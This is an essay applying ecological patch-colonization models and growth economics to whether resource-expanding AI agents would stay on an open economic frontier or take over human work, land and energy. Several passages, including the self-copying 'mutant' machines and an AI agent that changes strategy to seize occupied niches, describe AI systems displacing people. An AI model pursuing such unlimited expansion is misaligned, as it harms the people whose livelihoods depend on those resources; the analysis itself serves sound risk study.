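# Whether New Niches Keep Opening or the Frontier Closes in an AI Economy

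## Why it matters whether new openings keep appearing

In ecology, the competition–colonization trade-off explains how two species can share the same ground when one of them wins every direct contest. The weaker species survives because it spreads faster and reaches empty ground first. Richard Levins and David Culver modeled this mathematically in 1971, and the model is still in use. *Routing Functions for Parameter Space Decomposition to Describe Stability Landscapes* (Cummings, Dahlin and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a test case for a new way of working out when such systems are stable.

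The explanation holds only while empty ground keeps appearing. That condition now matters outside ecology, because some writers hope that powerful AI systems whose goals always call for more resources will find room of their own and leave people alone. Invention, new markets and physical expansion might keep creating room in an economy full of such systems. But the room might also run out, and the systems might then turn to the work, land and energy that people depend on.

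### Weeds, grasses and gophers

In a prairie where perennial grasses cover most of the ground, an annual weed that sprouts among them usually dies in their shade. But when a pocket gopher tunnels, it pushes soil to the surface and buries a square metre of grass. The mound stays nearly bare for a season or two, and weeds can grow on it. The grass then comes back and crowds them out, but by then their seed has reached a fresher mound. The prairie always has weeds because new mounds keep appearing, even though the weeds don't last long on any one of them.

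A *patch* is a place that one occupant can hold, such as the ground under a mound or, in an economy, a market or a task. A *disturbance* is an event that empties an occupied patch, such as the gopher's digging or a forest fire. The weed is a *colonizer*, a type that reaches empty patches quickly but loses them when a stronger competitor arrives. The grass is a *competitor*, a type that spreads slowly but wins any patch it reaches. These labels are relative, so the same plant can be either one, depending on its neighbors. *Mammalian Herbivores Alter the Population Growth and Spatial Establishment* (2016) followed an annual prairie plant, *Chamaecrista fasciculata*, that tended to do worse where native plants grew thickly (the trend was not statistically significant) and better among small-seeded weeds.

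If the gophers leave, grass covers the last mounds and the weeds disappear, even though the weeds themselves haven't changed. Jones, Halpern and Niederer (2008), in *Plant Succession on Gopher Mounds in Western Cascade Meadows*, cite roughly similar experiments in which keeping gophers out of prairies typically made forbs (broad-leaved herbs) less common. In one of their own Oregon meadows, they noticed a large area with few mounds, where grasses dominated and forbs were almost absent. Other burrowing mammals have a similar effect on grass. *Patch and matrix characteristics determine the outcome of ecosystem engineering* (2022) compared 80 mounds of the lesser blind mole rat with plots a metre away and found less perennial grass on the mounds, as other studies had found for prairie dogs, pikas and marmots.

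But openings do not always help the species one would expect. When Jones and colleagues sampled 37 young and 37 old mounds in three meadows, they found no species that depended on the mounds, since every species growing there also grew in the undisturbed meadow. Weed seed was plentiful in the soil, yet the mounds had reached about 30 percent plant cover within a year or so, probably because buried plants grew back up and neighbouring plants spread in from the edge. Forbs did gain some share, making up 60–70 percent of the plant cover on the mounds compared with half in the meadow. So fugitive weeds can miss out even when bare ground keeps appearing, because surviving and neighbouring plants fill it first. Similarly, new openings in an economy may not go to the kind of AI agent one expects to fill them.

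### From the prairie to an economy

*Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) proposes that if AI agents are driven by their own survival, humans and AI can be treated as two species competing for economic opportunities, decision-making authority and computing power. For the question of whether new openings keep appearing, it is more useful to distinguish agents by how many resources their goals require than by whether they are human or AI. An *expansionist agent* is an AI system, or a firm run by one, whose goals always require more resources, while a *bounded agent* has goals that limited resources can meet.

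In *My thoughts on AI safety* (2025), the economics writer Noah Smith argues that AI agents may have bounded wants, because an AI able to rewrite its own goals could give itself a "bliss point", a level of satisfaction beyond which more water, land or energy adds nothing (the blog Marginal Revolution reprinted this passage as *Noah Smith on AI existential risk*, 2025). He thinks people are already moving the same way, since consumption of goods in rich societies has levelled off while spending has shifted to services.

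That may be right about many systems, but it would have to be right about nearly all of them to settle the matter, because even a few expansionist agents could multiply and come to outnumber bounded ones, which may not multiply at all. Lo and Zhao (2026) point out in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that this can happen without any system intending to reproduce, because model lineages spread through deployment and vary through training, and those whose behaviour leads to more copies become more common.

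The *frontier* is whatever resources, markets or tasks are within reach and not yet occupied. The *settled human niche* is the work, land, energy and markets from which people now live. If some expansionists exist, the hope is that they will live on the frontier, as the weeds live on the mounds, while people and bounded agents keep the settled ground. In this analogy the AI is the weed and people are the grass, the stronger party on their own ground. Frank Tipler's *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015) predicts that AIs will leave Earth for good because they have the whole universe to expand into. Smith instead proposes a policy of speeding up the development of space so that people and machines compete less for scarce things.

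Coexistence can last only if expansion slows down or new openings keep appearing about as fast as the expansionists can use them. A fixed frontier eventually fills, and making it much larger delays that surprisingly little. If expansionists double their holdings every ten years, they will fill a frontier a thousand times the size of their current holdings in about a century, and one a million times the size in about two.

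In a *closed frontier*, no new niches open, and an agent can gain only what another loses. The prairie comparison fits less well here. A weed that runs out of mounds dies out without harming the grass, but an AI agent that runs out of new niches could change its methods and compete for occupied ones, so closure might harm the existing occupants.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, 2025) describes a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either consumer goods or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves too readily, and they can't be perfectly distinguished from the rest in the market. The mutants spread until all economic activity consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero. This happens through ordinary buying and selling, without any need for force.

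An open frontier does not by itself keep expansionists out of settled niches, because an agent that always benefits from having more would benefit from taking both. It might stay on the frontier if unoccupied niches were easier to take than occupied ones. New openings are therefore necessary but not sufficient for the hope that expansionists will leave settled niches alone.

### Three sources of openings

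Openings in an economy come about in three ways, and they differ most in what they do to whoever is already there.

| Source of the opening | In the prairie | In an economy | Who held the patch before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patches vacated | A gopher buries a stand of grass | A better product makes an older one obsolete | An existing firm or its workers |
| Patches added | No close counterpart | Someone invents a product or task that replaces nothing | Nobody |
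| Patches newly reached | Seed crosses a river to bare ground | New land, energy or space comes within reach | Nobody, if the place really was empty |

Patches become vacant through *creative destruction*, growth in which a new product or firm replaces an old one. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt modeled it mathematically in 1992 and shared the 2025 economics prize for that work. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2025) explains that when a better product enters the market, the companies selling the older one lose out. Each opening therefore comes out of an existing patch, and where people held that patch, the settled human niche shrinks by as much as the expansionists' room grows. Rapid creative destruction could look like a wide-open frontier while being the takeover that the frontier was supposed to prevent. Unlike plants, the occupants can also resist being replaced.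 The Academy warns that established companies and interest groups will block innovation if nobody manages the conflict.

A *new variety* is a product or task added to the economy without replacing an existing one. Hadfield and Koh think AI agents could speed up research enough to bring new varieties into existing markets and open new ones. This doesn't directly take away anyone's existing niche. But the new activity still needs inputs, and some of these are *fixed factors*, such as land, that investment cannot increase. If ten new industries all need land in the same valley, they will compete for it with each other and with the people who live there.

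Computing power is different because firms can build more of it, but the supply at any moment is limited. Its price to a user is its *opportunity cost*, which is what it would have earned in its best other use. Suppose a machine can do a set of accounts in an hour, but could earn ten dollars in that hour if used for drug design. Having the machine do the accounts then costs ten dollars, so a person who charges eight keeps the work. As long as computing power stays scarce, new varieties can protect human jobs in this way by creating more valuable uses for the machines.

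Newly reached patches come from physical expansion: unused land, uncaptured energy, and eventually space. They seem the safest of the three kinds for present occupants, and they are the kind Tipler and Smith have in mind. They are also the most obviously subject to physical limits.

Patches can also disappear permanently, which ecologists call *habitat loss*. Building a car park over a prairie causes habitat loss, unlike a gopher mound, which is a disturbance. Burning a deposit of fuel is an economic example of habitat loss, since nobody can burn it again. Activity that opens a new market but uses up something irreplaceable may reduce the total number of patches.

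Past growth does not guarantee that new openings will keep appearing. According to the Academy, stagnation was normal for most of human history. Important discoveries came now and then and sometimes raised incomes, but growth always levelled off afterwards. It has been sustained only in the last two centuries, which is a short record on which to base a claim about permanent coexistence.

### The assumption underneath

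This hope rests on the assumption that agents good at expanding are worse at holding settled ground. If an agent can both reach empty patches first and win occupied ones, the hope fails, because that agent does not depend on the frontier and more openings would at best slow it down for a while.

The assumption of a trade-off between competing and colonizing is shaky even for plants. Cadotte and colleagues (2006), in *On Testing the Competition-Colonization Trade-Off in a Multispecies Assemblage*, acknowledge that many field studies have looked for it and not found it. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2019), in *The competition–dispersal trade‐off exists in forbs but not in graminoids*, estimated competitive and dispersal ability in an alpine grassland in Xinjiang from four traits, including seed mass and height. Most forbs were good at one or the other, but the grasses and their relatives showed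 no significant trade-off.

Where the trade-off does exist in plants, the reason is often physical. A plant with a given amount of energy can make many small seeds that travel or a few large ones that survive in shade. Software has no obvious comparable limit. Hadfield and Koh ask why one giant firm does not already produce everything. The traditional answers are that people communicate slowly, that they know more than they can put into words, and that most of them would rather not work, so somebody has to supervise them. AI agents could share information almost instantly, and their designers could try to build them with no inclination to shirk.

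Hadfield and Koh point out that an AI firm's production generates training data, which improves its agents, and that the firm can copy the improvement to all of them. A firm that holds a market may therefore get steadily better at holding it. Lower coordination costs could also let one firm keep the skills needed for many markets at once. In a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, as these costs fall, the economy switches suddenly from many specialized firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. These possibilities are theoretical, and Hadfield and Koh also note that AI agents may be harder for people to control and work with. Still, the possibilities point towards agents that are good at both expanding into new markets and holding the ones they have.

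Law probably provides the better argument for the assumption. People own land, sign contracts and hold licences. Hadfield and Koh observe that AI agents have no comparable system of identity and registration, and they raise the possibility of licensing rules for agents in regulated fields such as law and finance. Such rules could make it hard for an AI agent to take over occupied niches, however capable it is. But legislatures can repeal them, unlike the biological constraint that larger seeds take more resources to produce.

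### What the evidence can and cannot settle

No study tests the whole claim for AI. A full test would need to combine expansionist agents, people with a niche to lose, and a frontier that can open or close. Lo and Zhao's model includes something close to the first two. Its AI instances either spend some resources on helping people or spend everything on copying themselves. Spending everything on copying harms human population growth more as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. Over ten human generations, people survived in 52 percent of one set of 1,000 simulated histories with the same starting point and different random shocks.

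In those simulations the AI population can grow without limit, and people can die out anyway. This is weak evidence against the frontier hope, because Lo and Zhao specify the harm to people directly and, as they say, do not derive it from a model of production or resource allocation. Someone who believes in the frontier would reject that step, arguing that a huge AI population living elsewhere need not harm anybody. *The Interplanetary Habitable Zone* (2026) does model a frontier, with self-replicating agents spreading through the solar system, but its agents all share one set of goals and never compete.

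Each remaining kind of evidence covers only part of the question. Ecological models can show what happens to colonizers as openings become rarer, provided the trade-off holds, but not whether an economy resembles a prairie. Growth models include economic quantities such as wages, research and land, and their results depend heavily on what the modeller assumes about how hard new ideas are to find and how easily machines replace people. Physical estimates can set upper limits on land, energy and space, but they don't show who would get them.

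In experiments with microbes and simulated agents, researchers can deliberately close a frontier and watch the result. Nobody can do this with an economy, but bacteria have no equivalent of property law, which economies do have. Economic records show how often new work and new products have appeared and whom they displaced, but these records come from economies where people ran the firms. Observations of AI up to late 2026 are the only direct evidence about the systems in question, and they cover just a few years, during which people still decided where most of those systems were used.

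## Ecological models of what happens when patches stop opening

Ecologists can calculate how often new mounds must appear for the weed to survive. They model a landscape as many identical patches and track the share each species occupies.

In the original model, from Levins and Culver's *Regional Coexistence of Species and Competition between Rare Species* (1971), a competitor harms another species indirectly, by making it die out faster on patches they share or by making more of its new arrivals fail. A competitor that only hampers arrivals must stop all of them to exclude the other species. One that raises the rate of local extinction can exclude it far more easily, even when both species are rare. Levins and Culver calculate that a species living on 1 percent of patches can keep out another that would otherwise also hold 1 percent, if its presence roughly doubles the newcomer's rate of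 local extinction.

Alan Hastings published a simpler version in 1980, in which the competitor immediately takes over wherever it lands. David Tilman extended it to any number of species in 1994. Most later work starts from these equations.

### The equations

Let p₁ be the competitor's share of all patches and p₂ the colonizer's. Their shares change over time as follows:

dp₁/dt = c₁p₁(1 − p₁) − mp₁

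dp₂/dt = c₂p₂(1 − p₁ − p₂) − mp₂ − c₁p₁p₂

Each colonization rate, c₁ or c₂, is the number of patches that one occupied patch can reach in a period, such as a year. The competitor succeeds on any patch it doesn't already hold, so it gains c₁p₁(1 − p₁). Disturbance empties its patches at the rate m, so it loses mp₁. The colonizer doesn't appear in the competitor's equation because it never slows the competitor down.

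The colonizer can settle only on empty patches, so it gains c₂p₂(1 − p₁ − p₂). It loses mp₂ to disturbance and c₁p₁p₂ to competitors that land on its patches and push it out.

The competitor's share stops changing when it reaches 1 − m/c₁, which leaves a fraction m/c₁ of the landscape open. Suppose a few colonizers now arrive. Each of their patches founds c₂m/c₁ new ones per period. Each also faces a total risk of loss of m + c₁(1 − m/c₁), which comes to exactly c₁. The colonizer can therefore spread only if c₂m/c₁ is greater than c₁, or

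c₂/c₁ > c₁/m

The more completely the competitor fills the ground, the faster the colonizer must spread to persist. If the competitor leaves half the patches open, the colonizer must spread more than twice as fast. The textbook chapter *Coexistence via competition, dispersal, and storage* gives the example of an abandoned field where perennials end up occupying about 95 percent of the space. The annuals there would have to spread more than twenty times as fast as the perennials.

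The disturbance rate m cancels out of the colonizer's risk of losing a patch because fewer disturbances mean more competitors, whose extra takeovers exactly make up the difference. In a calmer landscape, colonizers therefore keep their patches no longer than before and have fewer places to go next.

### How disturbance divides the ground

The table gives the percentage of the original patches that each species holds once the shares settle, if the competitor spreads at 0.2 per period and the colonizer at 0.8.

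| Conditions | Competitor | Colonizer | Empty | Removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No disturbance | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| m = 0.05 | 75 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| m = 0.10 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| m = 0.15 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| m = 0.20 | 0 | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| m = 0.10, half the patches removed | 0 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 50 |

The colonizer needs disturbance above 5 percent per period to survive, and the competitor needs it below 20 percent. Between those limits they coexist, but any increase that helps the colonizer reduces the number of patches the competitor occupies. Raising disturbance from 5 to 15 percent reduces that number by two thirds.

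If people are the competitor, creative destruction would therefore affect the settled human niche too. Making mostly each other's products obsolete would not help the expansionists persist, because the textbook chapter's result for unequal loss rates implies that a competitor that never loses patches fills the whole landscape, however often the colonizer's patches turn over. In a landscape of fixed size, colonizers can persist only if the competitor keeps losing patches.

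The empty share stays at 25 percent for as long as both species survive, and even at the point where the colonizer disappears. It always equals c₁/c₂, the empty share the colonizer needs to replace its losses. Someone who counted vacant niches in an economy would therefore learn little about whether the colonizers were secure, and would have to measure how often niches changed occupants.

### When patches disappear for good

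Sean Nee and Robert May showed in 1992 that habitat loss has the opposite effect. If a fraction D of the patches is permanently destroyed, seeds that land there die, and the available space falls from 1 to 1 − D. The competitor then settles at a fraction 1 − D − m/c₁ of the patches, so it loses one patch for every patch removed. The colonizer settles at m/c₁ − (c₁/c₂)(1 − D), which rises with D because there are fewer competitors to displace it.

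With 10 percent disturbance, the competitor starts with half the patches and the colonizer with a quarter. Removing a quarter of the landscape cuts the competitor to 25 percent of the original patches and raises the colonizer to about 31 percent. Removing half eliminates the competitor and raises the colonizer to 37.5 percent, which is three quarters of the patches that remain. Further removal hurts the colonizer, but it survives until 87.5 percent of the landscape is gone.

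The competitor dies out first because it spreads too slowly to make up for the seed that lands where nothing grows. In this model, it disappears once the fraction of habitat destroyed reaches the share of patches it used to hold. That share may be small in a community of many species. In the textbook chapter's simulation of five species, the strongest holds 20 percent of the patches, and destroying a quarter of the habitat eliminates it.

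A "closing frontier" can therefore mean two different things. In the first case, patches still exist but nobody vacates them, so the colonizer dies out and the competitor takes everything. An economy in which AI firms ran out of new markets would resemble this case. In the second, patches vanish while disturbance continues, and the competitor dies out while the colonizer gains, at least for a while. An economy would resemble this case if AI firms permanently used up land or fuel, or if some owner could never lose its patches to anybody, since those patches would be lost to everyone else.

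#### The extinction debt

The competitor doesn't disappear at once. In *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt*, Tilman, May and colleagues (1994) called such delayed extinctions a debt because the destruction that causes them has already happened. In their model of many species, even moderate destruction eventually eliminates the best competitor. Further destruction eliminates the others in order, from the strongest competitor to the weakest, and causes more extinctions where the habitat is already fragmented.

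The worked example gives an idea of how long this takes. If half the patches vanish at random, the competitor immediately drops from 50 percent of the original landscape to 25 percent. From there its share follows the formula 1/(4 + 0.2t), where t is the number of periods since the loss. It still has 12.5 percent after 20 periods and about 4 percent after 100, although nothing remains that could save it except new habitat. (This is an especially slow case, because the removal only just reaches the fatal level.)

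If the model's logic carried over to people, they might hold a large part of the economy long after a change that would eventually push them out. They might not know it, because a survey of what they held at the time would look reassuring.

An extinction debt can be cancelled by restoring habitat in time. In the basic equations, any surviving population recovers once enough patches return. *Extinction debt repayment via timely habitat restoration* (2018) adds the realistic complication that small populations may colonize less efficiently. Recovery then fails below a minimum population, so restoration has to come before the species falls that low, which may be well before the last individuals die.

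The order of extinction is less certain than the delay. Mouquet, Matthiessen and colleagues (2011) also found a time lag using a different kind of model, but in their model habitat destruction harmed the weaker competitors more. The best competitors sometimes even benefited, which the researchers say corresponds well with field studies. Nee and May's result alone is therefore not enough to conclude that permanent losses in an economy must fall on people first.

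### When new patches keep being added

The equations so far assume a landscape of fixed size, but an economy can grow. The hope is that growth, through new varieties and newly reached territory, will provide openings without taking anything from anyone. Some simple algebra shows how much growth this requires.

Let the total number of patches, N, grow at the rate g per period, with each new patch starting out empty. Assume that arrivals land at random across the whole landscape and that each occupied patch sends out as many as before. The number of patches the competitor holds, n₁, changes according to

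dn₁/dt = c₁n₁(1 − p₁) − mn₁

Its share is p₁ = n₁/N. Since the total is growing at the rate g, the share grows more slowly than the holdings do, by exactly g:

dp₁/dt = c₁p₁(1 − p₁) − (m + g)p₁

The same step works for the colonizer, so m becomes m + g in the equations for shares, and the colonizer survives if m + g is greater than c₁²/c₂. With no disturbance, growth alone has to exceed c₁²/c₂, which is 5 percent per period for the rates used here.

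In the model, the hope that the frontier stays open holds up when the landscape itself grows. At 10 percent growth and no disturbance, the competitor has 50 percent of the patches and the colonizer 25 percent, the same shares as with 10 percent disturbance and no growth. But the competitor now loses no patches to disturbance, and the number it holds doubles about every seven periods, as the landscape does. Even if growth exceeded the competitor's own rate of 20 percent, so that its share fell towards zero, the number of patches it holds would keep increasing.

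The colonizer needs the number of patches to grow at a compound rate, and a fixed number of new patches each period is not enough. Suppose a landscape of 1,000 patches gains 100 every period. It grows by 10 percent at first, but by only 5 percent once it has 2,000 patches, ten periods later. The growth rate keeps falling, and the colonizer eventually dies out even though 100 new patches still appear every period, because the competitor has become so widespread that it reaches most of them too soon.

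The threshold also depends heavily on how quickly the competitor follows. If the competitor's colonization rate doubled from 0.2 to 0.4, the growth needed for coexistence would quadruple, from 5 to 20 percent. If both species' rates doubled, it would rise to 10 percent. Technology that speeds up everybody's expansion therefore raises the growth needed, while anything that slows people and bounded agents in entering new markets lowers it. The 5 percent comes from invented rates and shouldn't be compared directly with any country's economic growth. Measured rates of product replacement could supply a more realistic value for m, but someone would also have to estimate how fast each type moves into new niches.

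The nearest published result is in *Extinction Thresholds and Metapopulation Persistence in Dynamic Landscapes* by Keymer, Marquet and colleagues (2000), who modeled a single species on patches that continually appear and vanish. Their model also adds an extra rate to the ordinary rate of loss, but it is the rate at which patches are destroyed, whereas g only dilutes each species' share. Their formula shows that survival depends on how long patches last. Suppose a species has a colonization rate of 1 and a local extinction rate of 0.1, and half the sites are habitable at any time. If patches last ten periods on average, the species occupies 60 percent of them. If they last only two and a half, it dies out, even though the amount of habitat is the same. New markets that close within months might likewise fail to support anyone who depends on them for a living.

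### When occupants can't be pushed out

All of this assumes that the competitor can evict colonizers. Yu and Wilson (2001), in *The competition-colonization trade-off is dead*, objected that many plants can't. A seed that lands under a mature tree won't displace the tree, even if the seed might have grown into a stronger competitor. Young plants only compete to replace adults that die of other causes. Yu and Wilson showed that under these conditions the trade-off alone can't produce coexistence.

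Removing the evictions from Hastings's equations shows why. Both species can then settle only on empty ground, so the competitor's strength no longer helps it. With 10 percent disturbance, the competitor needs half the landscape to be empty to replace its losses, while the colonizer needs only an eighth. The colonizer therefore keeps filling patches well after the competitor has started to shrink, and it ends up with 87.5 percent of the landscape while the competitor has none.

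If people correspond to the grass, they would have to win back niches that AI agents had entered first, and it isn't obvious that they could. If early entrants to a market usually keep it, an economy may be closer to Yu and Wilson's model than to Hastings's. In that case, with rapid turnover, whoever filled vacancies fastest would gradually take over the settled niches.

Security of tenure would protect people better in an economy that grew without any disturbance. With no evictions, no disturbance and 10 percent growth, the same equations again give the colonizer a share approaching 87.5 percent and the competitor a share approaching zero. But the competitor never loses a patch, and its holdings still grow by 2.5 percent per period. People in that position would have more than they started with, while making up an ever smaller part of a growing economy. The equations don't show whether they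 could keep their legal protection as their share fell, which is a political question.

#### Ways to rescue coexistence

Yu and Wilson did find that the two species can coexist without evictions if patches are close together in some places and far apart in others. Species that differ in how far they travel and how many seeds they produce can then divide the landscape between them. Where habitat is lost then matters as well as how much, because destroying the sparse areas would harm different species than destroying the dense ones.

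In *Competition–colonization trade-off between perennial plants*, Kisdi and Geritz (2003) proposed that chance can let a weaker species persist. If the stronger species has a limited number of seeds and they scatter at random, some vacant sites receive none, and the weaker species can establish itself there. When an average of one strong seed lands on each site, about 37 percent of sites get none. With an average of five, fewer than 1 percent do. The weaker species therefore depends on the stronger one producing too few seeds to reach every site. This plausibly describes human firms, which regularly overlook opportunities, but it would not describe well an AI system that could examine every vacancy at little expense.

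Kisdi and Geritz also found that coexistence could collapse without warning when the weaker species' adults lived much longer, for example when 90 percent survived each season compared with 60 percent of the stronger species' adults. As sites became scarcer, the stronger species could crash from a healthy population to extinction. Restoring the lost sites didn't bring it back, because the weaker species' long-lived adults already occupied too many sites. In one case, ecologists would have to add sites until the stronger species could return, then remove some so that both could coexist. The effect fades if the stronger species can sometimes evict adults, so whether a takeover can be reversed depends on how well the new occupants can keep their sites.

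In many real contests, eviction is probably neither certain nor impossible. *Coexistence coalitions in propagule disperser quasi-communities* (2026) describes a model by Calcagno in which the chance of eviction changes smoothly with the difference between two species' colonization rates. General conditions for coexistence are harder to derive for this model, but in the cases Calcagno examined, the two species could still coexist stably.

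#### Being quick to use an opening

A plant may also survive because it makes better use of newly opened ground, whether or not it gets there first. *Models Suggesting Field Experiments to Test Two Hypotheses Explaining Successional Diversity* (Pacala and Rees, 1998) calls this advantage the "successional niche". An early species grows quickly while light and nitrogen are plentiful, and reproduces before the slower species has used them up. Even if the slower species has a seedling on every patch from the start, the early species is still present on a fraction m/(m + γ) of them, where m is the disturbance rate and γ is the rate at which the early species loses these shared patches. If m is 0.1 and γ is 0.4, that fraction is 20 percent.

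Pacala and Rees proposed separating the two explanations by flooding plots with seed from both species. The early species would vanish if it had depended on arriving first, because its rival would now be everywhere, but it would persist if it had depended on fast growth. They suspected that small gaps favour fast growers, because these gaps usually already contain seeds or seedlings of the dominant plants, and that large, severe disturbances favour species that disperse well. The gopher mounds in Oregon fit that suggestion, since they buried the plants beneath them and neighbouring plants soon filled the space.

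The same distinction could apply to AI. An expansionist agent might do well in new markets because it notices them before anyone else, or because it can make most of its profit in the months before established firms respond. The second kind could survive even if every rival spotted the opening on the same day. It would also be less of a threat to the settled type when habitat disappears, since habitat loss causes no extinctions in the pure form of Pacala and Rees's model. But both kinds need new openings, and the second kind's share is zero if m is zero.

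### Is there a best amount of disturbance?

According to the *intermediate disturbance hypothesis*, variety is greatest at intermediate levels of disturbance, because too little disturbance eliminates colonizers and too much eliminates competitors. Joseph Connell made the hypothesis famous in 1978 with examples from rainforests and coral reefs. Sousa (1979) found supporting evidence on a field of seashore boulders, where those that overturned at an intermediate rate had more species than those that moved rarely or often. Three species of red algae survived there by colonizing openings that disturbances had recently made. Over two year-long periods, more of their local populations died out or newly appeared than stayed the same size.

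The evidence across studies is much weaker. About 80 percent of more than a hundred studies did not find the predicted peak in diversity at intermediate disturbance. Bongers, Poorter, Hawthorne and Sheil found one in data on 331,567 trees across 2,504 one-hectare plots in Ghana, but disturbance explained little of the variation in diversity outside dry forests.

Critics also object to the reasoning behind some versions of the hypothesis. Disturbance relieves competition by lowering the numbers of all species, but it also makes each species easier to drive out, because a population that is already losing members can withstand less competition. Merely slowing competition down doesn't change which species wins. This criticism doesn't apply to the patch model, because disturbance there creates ground that one species reaches sooner than the other.

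Planas-Sitjà, Iritani and Cronin (2026), in *Disentangling the interactive effects of anthropogenic disturbances on biodiversity*, combined the trade-off with disturbance, habitat loss and the spatial arrangement of habitat. They gave the colonizer a colonization rate of 0.9 and the competitor 0.2, and set disturbance at 1, 5 or 10 percent. At 1 percent, the competitor excluded the colonizer unless much of the habitat was gone. At 5 percent, the two could coexist under the widest range of conditions, and at 10 percent they could coexist only if little habitat was lost. These results agree fairly well with the simple formula. Without habitat loss, their equations reduce to Hastings's, and the disturbance threshold for coexistence at these rates is about 4.4 percent.

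The arrangement of habitat usually mattered less than the amount, but clumping good patches together helped the competitor. If half the landscape is uninhabitable, the offspring of a species that hardly travels land on good ground nearly always when the habitat is clumped and about 68 percent of the time when it is scattered. The offspring of a species that travels everywhere land on good ground 50 percent of the time in both landscapes. Perhaps people and established firms would also compete better if new markets opened next to the ones they already knew.

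With ten or more species, the single peak in diversity could split into several. With fifty, diversity rose and fell rapidly as habitat loss increased, because the rise or fall of one strong competitor made room for some species and shut out others. Planas-Sitjà and colleagues note that researchers who measured diversity at only three levels of disturbance could find almost any pattern. This may help explain the mixed evidence for the hypothesis, though it also makes the model harder to refute. For an economy with many kinds of agent, it suggests that there may be no single rate of turnover that suits everyone, and that a small change in the rate could greatly affect one group but barely affect another.

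### Colonizers that can change their strategy

Once disturbance and growth have stopped in these models and the competitor has spread everywhere, the colonizer settles no new patches, and its remaining patches last five periods on average at the rates used above. The colonizer dies out without contesting any patch the competitor holds.

An AI agent in the colonizer's position might try to gain the ability to take the competitor's patches, and it could have reason to do so well before the frontier closed. With 10 percent disturbance, a quarter of the patches are empty and the competitor holds half, so the colonizer would have three times as many targets as before. If it kept its colonization rate of 0.8 and won every contest, it would end up with 87.5 percent of the landscape. The former competitor could then spread only into empty patches, and to survive it would need a colonization rate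 above 6.4, 32 times its actual rate.

Evolution is the closest natural equivalent to changing strategy. Kisdi and Geritz argue that when species can evolve, the outcome depends on how much seed output a species must give up to compete well. If it must give up a lot, as plants with large seeds do, the two types can go on coexisting. If it gives up little, perhaps because it poisons its neighbours with a chemical, both species evolve roughly the same seed output and the better competitor excludes the other. Software looks more like the second case.

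A trade-off between competitive strength and colonization that lets two fixed types coexist won't necessarily do so once the types can evolve. In *The ecological and evolutionary assembly of competitive communities in dynamic landscapes*, Pillay (2006) found that if the stronger competitor always wins, evolution drives species towards ever greater competitive strength and ever poorer colonization, until they become so rare that chance events drive them extinct. When Pillay made the outcome of each contest uncertain, stable communities could evolve.

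Some changes of behaviour avoid conflict. *Nonlinear competition avoidance favors coexistence in microbial populations* (2026) models microbes that start moving in response to competition, and finds that this helps different species coexist. Agents that moved away from crowded markets could have a similar effect. But moving away only works if there is somewhere else to go. Laboratory experiments with microbes are a better guide than equations to what living things do when there isn't.

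*Dispersal diversity buffers species vulnerability to local extinction* (2026) notes that an alien species' effect on a whole community would depend on how it balances competing and dispersing, compared with the species already there. An AI agent that can change strategy can shift that balance. As openings become rare, empty niches take longer to find, and taking an occupied one eventually becomes easier than finding an empty one, unless law or organized resistance makes that harder too.

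## Growth models on whether innovation keeps creating openings

The patch equations take as given the rate m at which occupied patches empty and the rate g at which new ones appear. Growth economists try to explain rates like these by asking what an innovation costs and who profits from it. Gophers dig mounds whether or not weeds need them, but in a growth model someone has to pay for each opening, so openings keep coming only while innovation is worth its cost.

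In Aghion and Howitt's model of creative destruction, firms take niches from one another, while in Paul Romer's model of new varieties, innovation adds niches. In Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's model, new tasks create work for people while automation takes other work away. These economists had human inventors and workers in mind, so their models need some adjusting to show who would fill the openings if AI could do new tasks as readily as old ones.

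### Better products and the firms they replace

In Aghion and Howitt's model, firms pay researchers to find a better version of an existing product. The firm that succeeds takes over the market and earns monopoly profits until another firm does the same to it. Suppose the product earns π a year, the interest rate is r, and successors arrive at an average rate of x a year. The innovation is then worth

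V = π/(r + x)

because the risk of losing the market lowers the value of future profits in the same way that interest does. Firms keep entering research until an innovation is worth only what it costs. If it costs F, turnover settles at

x = π/F − r

If a product earns 10 million dollars a year and costs 50 million to develop, and the interest rate is 5 percent, turnover is 15 percent a year. A new leader then takes over about every seven years.

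The turnover rate x corresponds to the disturbance rate m. Its formula has no term for the number of researchers available, so adding many AI researchers would speed up turnover only if they made innovations cheaper relative to what they earn. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of growth models that they have since revised, conclude that automating research may fail to raise the growth rate in models of this kind. If improvements arrived ever faster, each innovator's expected monopoly would shrink towards nothing, and nobody would pay for the next improvement. They also describe a model by Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which partial automation slows growth. In that model, innovation takes two stages and AI speeds up only one. This shortens the time during which success in the other stage is profitable, so firms invest less in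 that stage.

In the basic version of Aghion and Howitt's model, outsiders do all the research, because a firm that already holds the market would partly be replacing its own profits. Turnover is therefore an opportunity for newcomers, including AI-run firms. Suppose human-run firms hold every market today but win only one in ten of the contests that follow. After ten years, they hold about 43 percent of markets if turnover is 10 percent a year, and 22 percent if it is 20 percent. In both cases their share keeps falling towards 10 percent, the rate at which they win new contests, so faster turnover changes how quickly they lose ground but not the share they eventually keep.

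### New products beside the old ones

In Paul Romer's 1990 model, an invention is a design for a new kind of capital good, such as a machine. The design's owner holds a permanent patent and rents out the machines. Each kind of good adds separately to output, so an extra dollar's worth of trucks has no effect on how useful another computer would be. As a result, new goods never make old ones obsolete. Romer says this is unrealistic but keeps the mathematics simple. Because he assumed that new products don't displace existing ones, the model can't serve as evidence that they don't.

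If the assumption holds, existing producers keep their revenue. Trammell and Korinek point out that in a model like Romer's, spending on each old product stays constant while its share of all spending falls towards zero. They compare this with horses and sailboats. Motors replaced both in most uses, but total spending on horses and sailboats has since gone up and down without approaching zero. Steady spending doesn't guarantee work for as many horses, though, and the human niche could likewise keep its dollar value while supporting fewer people.

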